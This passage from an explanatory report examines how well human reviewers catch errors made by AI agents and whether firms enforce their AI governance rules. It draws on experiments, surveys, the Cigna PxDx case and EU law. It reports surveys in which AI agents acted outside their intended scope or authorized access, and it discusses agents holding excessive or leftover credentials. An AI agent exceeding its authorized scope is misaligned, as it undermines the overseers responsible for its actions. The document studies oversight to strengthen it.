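A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's answer despite evidence against it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion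 was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Reviewers also lose vigilance when errors are rare. A clerk who finds only one wrong refund a week soon expects to find none. Too many approval requests cause a related problem, approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust.

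Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some reviewed every action. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. The rule writers blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who reviewed every action. They had mostly set their rules to "ask", then said yes when prompted. The two groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the difference in blocking rates.

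### Experiments with people checking AI output

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each worker saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with an error. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts.

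Given that pattern, a clerk at the refund desk would probably notice a refund of 810 dollars instead of 180, but could easily miss that the agent had misread a clause in the returns policy. The misreading usually costs more because the agent repeats it.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, although it was only £0.75. Workers made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right value as well as reject the wrong one. Workers with a more negative view of AI caught more errors.

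Programmers in a laboratory study missed most of the hidden faults in code written by an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

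Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had actually performed, though practice may explain part of that gain.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small to show how long the effect lasts.

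Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients do a task much like the clerk's. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed about two thirds of them on average. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error.

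The lowest figure comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which has a product to promote. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

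Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But even if real users caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would miss most of them.

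Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than in ordinary work. More than half the figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' test were wrong, as were four of the 18 replies to patients. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to what a clerk sees. They caught the smallest share of errors. The tasks differ too much for this to prove that rare errors are harder to catch, but a firm should not expect its staff to match the better results.

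### Anthropic's study of experienced users

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how people supervise Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the tool run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work between a user's instruction and the point where the tool stops.

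Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

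The same figures could also reflect weaker checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help.

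The data don't show which reading is correct because they don't include the errors that users missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The chart covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually trusting, or unusually skilled, in their first week.

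Anthropic's default settings required new users to approve each action, so part of the change may be people turning off a setting they never wanted. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test, and that the change may be slower or different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

The August experiment suggests that both readings are partly right. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Most single actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But the testers' 13.6% shows that those approvals provided little protection, so users who give them up lose less than it might seem. Testing whether watching the agent works better would require randomly assigning users to approve actions or monitor the agent, planting errors, and counting what each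 group misses.

### The arithmetic of review

Without the money and the days, the earlier loss formula gives the number of errors that get through a review:

errors that get through = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The retailer usually handles 1,000 refunds a day. If 2% of them are wrong and clerks catch 80% of the errors, four errors get through each day. Suppose the retailer then buys a better model that gets only 0.5% wrong. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about the clerks. All the figures are invented.

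| Model | Wrong refunds proposed per day | Share caught | Wrong refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| New | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| New | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| New | 5 | 0% | 5 |

If four clerks share the work, each would see about one error a day from the new model, compared with five from the old one, so they are likely to relax somewhat. If they relax until they catch only 20% of errors, the new model will lead to exactly as many wrong payments as the old one, even though it makes only a quarter as many errors. If they stop reading altogether, the retailer will be worse off than with the old model.

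Clerks could also check less for a good reason. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a mathematical model describes a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Each extra minute is less likely than the last to find something, so the worker stops when another minute is no longer worth it. If errors become rarer, that moment comes sooner. The error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile is

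threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

In Lijo's example, it takes an average of five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it, and 600 to deal with one that gets through, which gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The worker lets errors through in 0.85% of cases whether the AI is wrong 10% or 2% of the time. A better AI saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold and the worker stops checking.

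Overconfidence makes reviewers miss more errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, using briefs with nine figures each. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

There is less direct evidence that people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves. The decline over a session in Anthropic's test is some evidence for this, but Beck and colleagues found that workers who first saw three correct figures were no less careful afterwards than those who first saw three wrong ones. Three correct figures may be too few to make people complacent.

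### When sampling or limits work better

Whether it is worth having clerks approve every refund depends on what their time costs. If each refund takes a minute to review and a clerk costs 24 dollars an hour, reviewing all 1,000 costs 400 dollars a day. With the old model, the clerks stop 16 wrong refunds of 40 dollars each, which saves 640 dollars. With the new model, they save at most 160 dollars, even if they stay just as careful.

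The retailer could instead review only the refunds where an error would be expensive. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are large or unusual, and the two errors among them account for 170 of the 200 dollars overpaid each day. Reviewing each of those refunds for two minutes costs 80 dollars, and clerks who catch 80% of the overpayments save 136 dollars. The retailer can cap the other 900 refunds to keep their errors small, and check a random sample to see whether the error rate is rising.

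*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a more formal way of choosing which cases to review. The AI, or a second system that checks it, gives each decision a confidence score, and the method aims to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that nobody reviews below a set limit. Errors can be identified only through review, so a retailer that stopped reviewing refunds with high confidence scores would never discover that the agent was misreading a clause in those cases.

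The method counts an error as missed only if nobody reviewed the case, so it assumes that reviewers catch every error in the cases they review. The experiments show that this can be far from true. Any sample used to justify automation has the same problem. Lijo calculates that 352 cases must be checked without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. If the checkers catch only 40% of errors, about the share the programmers caught, the same result is compatible with an error rate of about 2.1%. It's better to have two people check a small sample thoroughly than to have everyone skim a large one.

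Having a person approve every case is still better when cases are few and a single error would be serious and hard to reverse. Anthropic promotes its automatic reviewer but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a real review requires

Reviewers need time to find errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the fault, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for it. Those who succeeded also spent a larger part of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading. A firm that measures its clerks by cases closed per hour discourages them from spending this time on review.

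Reviewers also need evidence beyond the AI's own account of its work. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers about a document. People worked faster with either AI-written explanations or relevant source passages than when they searched the whole document, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more wrong ones. At the refund desk, the clerk should see the order and the policy clause, not just the agent's explanation of why the customer qualifies.

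Good evidence can make a large difference to human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited supporting documents when helping people check court claims over unpaid debts. Compared with unassisted review, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, and reviews took less time. The experiment compared people working with and without AI, which is the comparison that matters most to a firm choosing between the two. It did not measure how many of the AI's errors people caught.

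A reviewer who notices an error must also be able to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, yet they rarely changed their own ratings. At work, a reviewer who refuses may have to write a justification, annoy a manager or miss a target. Beck and colleagues found that people correct less when a correction takes more effort, so a simple improvement may be to make refusing a refund as quick as approving one and let somebody else work out the right amount.

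Finally, the retailer has to measure refusals. A refusal rate of 1% could mean that the agent makes few errors or that the clerks aren't checking its work. To tell the difference, the retailer can slip 50 deliberately wrong refunds a month into the queue, with the payment system set to block them if a clerk approves. If the clerks refuse 20, they are catching about 40%, though with a sample of that size the true share is probably between 26% and 55%. The planted errors should include misread clauses as well as wrong digits. Recording how long each approval took would also help.

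### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor could refuse payment on the grounds that the treatment was not medically necessary. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

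That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully, since 1.2 seconds is an average, but nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so most of these refusals were automated, with a doctor's name attached. The software was much simpler than a language model, but the same thing can happen wherever a person approves a machine's proposals in bulk.

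In a written reply to ProPublica, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system let it automatically approve correctly coded claims. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures and called the portrayal inaccurate.

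Faster payment is a good reason to automate approvals, because the insurer pays for any that are wrong. It is a much weaker reason to automate refusals, because the patient bears the consequences of a wrong one. The retailer could likewise let its agent pay small refunds alone and send every refusal to a clerk.

### When the law treats a review as real

European law already considers more than who nominally makes a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the firm must then let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

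The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

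The ruling sets no percentage at which a lender relies too strongly on a score. But a bank whose loan officers accept nearly every recommendation from a vendor's credit model may still fall under Article 22, even if the officers sign each decision. The same is true of the retailer if its recruiters never open the applications that its CV-ranking tool ranks lowest. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the rule with token human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A wrongly refused 40-dollar refund would probably not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

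Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and consumer credit. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such safeguards depend on what the overseer can actually do. It cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make people's decisions about defendants awaiting trial more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial gap in those decisions.

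Firms do not yet have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers hiring and credit scoring. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that date and says the rules for other high-risk systems will follow in 2028. Until the hiring rules apply, a rejected job applicant in the EU who suspects that nobody read their CV has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

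## Are tiered controls enforced in practice?

Most large American companies have an AI policy, and many of their managers admit that staff don't always follow it. In the three surveys with the most direct questions about enforcement, between about 30% and just over 50% of respondents whose firms have a given rule say the firm doesn't enforce it consistently. None of the survey results compares assistive, reviewed and automated use, so they can't show whether firms enforce their rules best where AI has the most autonomy. Companies that sell AI controls or advice paid for most of these surveys.

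### Four claims about one rule

Suppose the retailer's policy requires a clerk to approve every AI refund above 50 dollars. A manager who says that the retailer "has controls on AI refunds" could mean any of four things:

- The policy exists: the rule is in a document.
- It covers the use: the rule applies to every agent that can pay refunds, including one that a vendor added to the helpdesk software last month.
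- Staff and software apply it: refunds above 50 dollars really do wait for a clerk.
- Someone can prove it: an outsider can match each large refund to an approval that came first.

Having a policy doesn't mean that it covers every use of AI, that staff follow it, or that records prove they do. For example, a retailer might have 20 uses of AI and one policy. The policy covers 16 of the uses, staff follow it consistently in ten, and the retailer has records to prove this for six. Its manager could truthfully answer 100%, 80%, 50% or 30%, depending on whether the question is about having a policy, coverage, compliance or records. Which uses the policy omits also matters. If the automated refund desk is one of the four, the agent that pays out money has no rules, even though the drafting tools do.

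### Whether a policy exists and covers the use

The highest figure for written policies comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY. In its survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Zapier, which sells software for automating work, paid for a survey of 548 US executives at companies with at least 500 employees. In that survey, 91% had policies, according to Kutch's report for Zapier (2026, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*).

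Broader samples give much lower figures. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and found that 38% had a formal AI policy at work, up from 28% a year earlier, and 25% had no active policy (ISACA, 2026). In a PEX Network survey of more than 200 professionals, 43% of organizations had a policy, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*. These results could differ even if everyone answered honestly, because a listed company worth a billion dollars has lawyers and auditors who will ask for a policy.

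Employees may not know about the policy their managers describe. In a LexisNexis survey of professionals, 42% weren't sure whether their organization had a generative AI policy. A clerk who has never heard of the 50-dollar rule can't follow it, though the payment system could still enforce it.

Policies are less likely to cover AI agents. In EY's survey, 91% of companies were piloting or deploying agents, and about half of those had not updated their governance for the risks. An existing rule can still cover agents. For example, a rule that any refund above 50 dollars needs approval works whether a clerk or an agent proposes the refund. But a rule that staff must check AI drafts before sending them has no effect once the agent sends its own messages.

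In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. One of the missing pieces Deloitte names is a clear boundary between what an agent may decide alone and what needs a person's approval. But "mature" is vague, and respondents judged it for themselves. In a later EY survey with Oxford Economics, only 6% reported full control coverage of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

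Agents that employees build themselves are a common gap in controls. EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let staff build agents, and that 60% of those companies had organization-wide policies for it. Roughly a quarter of all the companies therefore let staff build agents without an organization-wide policy.

A firm also can't tell whether its policy covers an agent it doesn't know about. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 47% of organizations in one survey could not reliably list all their agents. The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted it for Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents and presents the survey in *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

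Fewer respondents admit that they couldn't find an unauthorized agent. The figure was 26% in EY's survey and 21% in Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned. Both figures are probably too low, because a firm that misses an agent doesn't know it.

### Whether staff follow the policy

Estimates of how often staff ignore the rules range from 28% to 79%, largely because the questions differ. Two more surveys supply some of these figures. In March, EY (2026) published a poll of 500 leaders, from directors upward, at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that the research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS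 TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) identifies this as an 11-market survey by Avanade, a technology consultancy.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zapier, May 2026 | Employees work around governance to deploy or change AI workflows faster, either widely or in specific teams | 79% of executives |
| EY, January–February 2026 | Department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight | 52% of initiatives |
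| EY, published September 2026 | The company bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline | 47% of decision-makers |
| Avanade, published November 2026 | People use AI in ways the compliance team would not approve of | 32% of decision-makers |
| Zapier, May 2026 | Formal policies exist on paper, but the company doesn't enforce them consistently | 28% of executives |

Zapier's 79% combines the 52% of respondents who called the problem widespread with the 27% who said it was concentrated in specific teams. A large company where one team ignores the rules therefore counts the same as one where everybody does.

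EY's 47% also doesn't distinguish a company that skipped one review two years ago from one that skips them weekly. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the 47% as decision-makers who know that their organization skipped a review. Those who hadn't heard about a skipped review wouldn't be counted, so the true share of companies may be higher. Neely's wording also leaves unclear whether the 47% refers to all 202 respondents or only those whose companies use agents.

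In EY's technology poll, executives estimated that 52% of projects go ahead without approval or oversight. They may never have heard of those projects, so they probably could not know the number accurately.

The executives' answers to Zapier's survey depended heavily on the wording of the questions. At least 24% called workarounds widespread but did not say that enforcement was inconsistent. 95% called their system of checks and balances appropriate, though about half of those saw room for improvement, so at least 74% reported workarounds and still considered the system appropriate. Perhaps many workarounds are trivial, such as fixing a typo in an agent's instructions without filling in a form, and the executives may also be complacent.

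Surveys are more informative when they ask separately about rules that a firm enforces and rules that it has only written down. EMA did this for the rule that each agent must have its own identity. It found that 54.5% of organizations had the rule and enforced it, while another 32.2% had it but did not enforce it consistently. The second group makes up 37% of organizations with the rule. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for a rule that staff must disclose when AI did a substantial part of their work. It reports that 18% required and enforced disclosure, while 20% required it but did not enforce it consistently, or 53% of those with the rule. For AI policies in general, Zapier's 28% equals 31% of the companies that have them.

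Identity rules, which concern agents, appear better enforced than disclosure rules, which mostly concern assistive use. The gap is more likely due to the kind of rule than to the AI's level of autonomy. An administrator can refuse to connect an agent that lacks its own account, but disclosure depends on employees reporting their own AI use. The samples also differ, since EMA surveyed IT leaders at large organizations and ISACA polled individual professionals.

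### What agents can access and what they do

In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said each agent received just what its task required. Another 38.1% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, while about 8% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

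At least 61% of respondents were therefore confident in their agents' access even though nobody had tailored it to the task. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks such confidence comes from having a policy and a sign-off procedure rather than any technical check. The figures fit this explanation, although they include respondents who were only "somewhat confident", which is a weak claim.

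EMA also found that 65% of organizations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access. TechInformed's breakdown shows that 29% of all organizations reported measurable impact and another 36% reported a near miss. SecureWorld understates the harm by describing the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would be about 19% of the whole sample. For seven of the 202 organizations, the first warning usually came from a customer or partner (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

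The near misses are ambiguous evidence about enforcement. If the retailer's agent proposes a $5,000 refund and the payment system blocks it, the agent has exceeded its scope but the control has worked. The control has failed if the refund goes through and a clerk happens to notice in time to cancel it.

EMA reports that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent deployment at 67.8% of organizations, which suggests that reviews have consequences. EMA interprets this as governance arriving late and getting in the way. That may be true of some delays, but it would be much more worrying if reviews never stopped anything.

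### Whether the firm can prove it

The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in ten industries in February and March 2026. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) says that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. This is not an estimate of how many would fail, because nobody audited the companies and the 78% would include leaders who were fairly confident of passing.

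Among organizations still piloting AI, 7% were very confident of passing such an audit, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Grant Thornton later describes the second group as ten times more likely to pass, but the data measure only confidence. The figures also don't compare levels of autonomy, because one company can fully integrate a tool that only drafts letters while another pilots an agent that issues refunds.

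In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the past 30 days. Optimism is less likely to distort this answer than a guess about a future audit, because a respondent can check it by asking a colleague for the record.

Other surveys offer weaker evidence of enforcement than their publicity suggests. Zapier reports that 80% of companies have "audit processes", but the executives it surveyed said only that they review their AI policy regularly. The retailer could review its 50-dollar rule every month without checking whether a 180-dollar refund waited for a clerk's approval.

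OneTrust, which sells governance software, and the publisher Information Security Media Group surveyed 180 security, technology and business leaders. Only 15% had a central framework fully in operation. Another 40% had a central framework they had not systematically put into operation, 30% left arrangements to each business unit, and 15% had nothing formal. PPC Land concludes that 85% "cannot verify" that their controls work consistently. The answers don't show this, because a business unit with its own rules may enforce them well and keep good records.

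According to EY findings reported by Neely, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews led to changes in deployment decisions. Companies that haven't done such a review probably have similar problems. The exact figure deserves less weight, because companies may review their riskiest projects first and a "problem" could be as minor as a missing form.

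### What an audit would test

Auditors can use records to check what managers can only estimate. To test the refund rule, an auditor should start with the payments and look for an approval for each one, because starting with the approvals would miss the refunds that nobody approved. If 5% of large refunds were paid without the clerk's approval, a random sample of 60 large refunds would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

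The auditor would also need to know who used each account. If the refund agent logs in as a clerk, every refund it pays carries that clerk's name. The retailer's records would then show a fully reviewed process even if no person had seen any of the refunds. The retailer therefore needs an identity rule for agents to prove that most other rules work.

In the Cigna case, doctors signed the refusals, but records of the average time spent per claim suggested that they hadn't properly reviewed them. Cigna disputes that portrayal. OpenAI's approval rates for its coding agent also count real actions, but like the Cigna figure, they come from one company.

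Bank supervisors can demand records of this kind, but many of the rules they would check them against are new or not yet in force, and British banks report their self-assessments to their own boards.

Comparing tiers would need evidence from inside the same firms. Avanade's survey comes close to providing this. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% of respondents said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. The same respondents answered questions about unapproved use, so Avanade could check whether it is correlated with greater autonomy. However, that would compare teams with more and less autonomous AI rather than the enforcement of each tier's rules.

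At the retailer, an auditor could calculate the share of refunds that were approved in advance at the reviewed desk and the share that passed through a working limit check at the automated desk. The drafting desk would be harder to audit because a clerk can paste a customer's complaint into a private chatbot without leaving a record in the retailer's systems. An audit based on logs would therefore make assistive use look better controlled than it is.

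Automated use should be the easiest tier to enforce, because software can block a forbidden action before it takes effect. But only 34.2% of firms in EMA's survey checked an agent's authorization at the moment it tried to act. The rest relied mainly on permissions granted earlier, sometimes with a periodic review.

### Why controls lapse

Deadlines are the best-documented reason, since EY asked about them directly. Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton told Axios (*The work AI boom is outrunning oversight*, 2026) that the "urgency to deploy has outpaced the urgency to create guardrails". It is less clear how many firms deliberately choose speed. In EY's technology poll, 85% put speed to market first and 15% chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", but few managers would choose an option that sounds so impractical. When Zapier offered more balanced options, 41% preferred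 to move fast and refine governance along the way, while 47% waited until governance and testing were complete. EY's respondents all came from technology companies, which may also explain part of the difference.

The person who objects to a launch may lack the power to stop it. Half of the technology leaders in EY's poll said their governance or ethics leaders could halt an important AI project that failed the company's safety standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive had to approve or intervene. A risk manager who has to call the chief executive to stop a launch has a strong reason to let a minor breach go, and the next breach may be more serious.

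Controls can lapse unintentionally when it's unclear who owns them. At the retailer, customer service might run the refund agent, IT might manage its account, and a vendor might supply the model. If alerts about unusual refunds go to an engineer who has left the company, each group could reasonably assume that another is handling them. In Zapier's survey, 41% of executives said responsibility for AI governance varied by department, and respondents often named several parties who would take the blame for a failed workflow. OneTrust found that 29% of organizations had no single owner for AI risk. One owner for all AI risk isn't always necessary, since a customer service manager may know more about refunds than a central committee does, but each control needs a named owner.

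In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organizations said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 54% reported having unsanctioned agents.

Shadow AI, which staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge, falls outside the tiers because nobody has classified it. In the LexisNexis survey, 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal approval and 55% paid for their own tools. Much of this use is presumably assistive, but it can still do damage. In EY's technology poll, 45% of leaders reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous year through unauthorized AI tools. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, interviewed by Avanade's researchers, described uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and said that "blocking access doesn't work". That manager did not need a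 clearer policy, but might have used an approved tool if it was good enough.

Other employees need clearer rules. The identity software company Okta commissioned a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers for its *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), which attributes governance failures partly to unclear policies. Fintech News Singapore's *Rapid AI adoption outpaces security policies in enterprises*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 35% of executives found their company's AI policies unclear, compared with 57% of workers.

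Shared and forgotten credentials weaken a control even when everyone remembers the rule. Only 3% of EMA's respondents said that agents share or inherit credentials from a person or another program, but nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of the person who deploys it, which creates a related problem. If a senior manager sets up the retailer's agent, it may be able to change bank details as well as pay refunds. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped permanently or indefinitely, and many of those agents still had working credentials. If the retailer tested one refund agent in spring and replaced it in summer, a cap on the new agent's account would not limit the old agent if its credentials still worked.

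Rules can also be so strict or slow that people go around them. In a OneTrust survey, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). This doesn't prove the rules were excessive, because some projects should be delayed. Avanade's results are more revealing, since 87% wanted faster authorization and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Giving every use the same review puts these goals in conflict, but reviewers could meet both by answering minor requests quickly and spending the time saved on serious ones.

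Overly strict controls on minor uses of AI can weaken enforcement for dangerous ones. Suppose the retailer's committee can review ten proposals a week and staff submit 30, most of them for things like summarizing meetings. After 12 weeks, 240 proposals are waiting, and a new one faces a delay of 24 weeks. Few people will wait that long to summarize a meeting, and those who get used to skipping the committee may skip it for a refund agent as well. If 24 of the 30 weekly proposals belong to a low tier with standard rules and no committee review, the committee can easily review the other six.

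### The interests of sponsors and respondents

The sponsors of these surveys benefit when governance looks inadequate. EY sells reviews of AI systems, Cequence sells security for agents, and Zapier sells the kind of built-in controls that its report recommends. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents EY's September findings in an article about "closing the confidence gap", and McLain is a deputy leader for AI in EY's assurance business. These interests affect which questions the sponsors ask and how they explain the results, but they don't make the answers false.

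In a Zapier survey, a smaller share of executives reported workarounds at companies with at least 5,000 employees (64%) than at smaller ones (about 81%). Zapier suggests that this is probably because leaders of huge companies can't see what their staff do, not because staff behave better. That could be right, but by this reasoning both high and low figures are evidence of poor governance. An earlier Zapier survey, *The future of AI governance in 2026*, found that governance constraints at least occasionally kept AI projects from reaching production at 93% of organizations. Staff may well ignore governance in some projects and have others blocked by it, but Zapier sells a remedy for both problems.

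Respondents may make their companies look better than they are. A technology chief who approved an agent would rather not report that it has too much access, and a board member may have been told that the policy is working. But a security manager who wants a larger budget gains from describing a serious problem. Job roles affect the answers. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54% of chief operating officers were concerned about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, compared with 20% of the technology chiefs who typically deploy them.

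These biases affect some figures more than others. The finding that nearly all large companies have policies is believable, because a policy is easy to write and easy to check. Admissions of inconsistent enforcement are also fairly credible, since they reflect badly on the respondent's own firm and the question isn't worded to favor an extreme answer. Broad figures such as 79% for workarounds are much less useful, because they include everything from a skipped form to an unapproved agent.

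Neely suggests that managers ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision at their company. Neely takes "never" to mean that the record is untested, not that it is clean. This would also be a good survey question, especially if respondents had to give the date and the AI use involved. Managers can sincerely overrate a policy, but it is harder for them to invent a specific case, such as a refund agent that reviewers sent back in March.

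## Do controls matched to autonomy prevent losses?

Controls suited to how a firm used its AI would probably have prevented several well-known workplace failures. It is much harder to tell whether firms with such controls lose less money overall, because the surveys that compare firms rely on managers' own estimates and don't test the effect of matching controls to autonomy.

### A government report with invented sources

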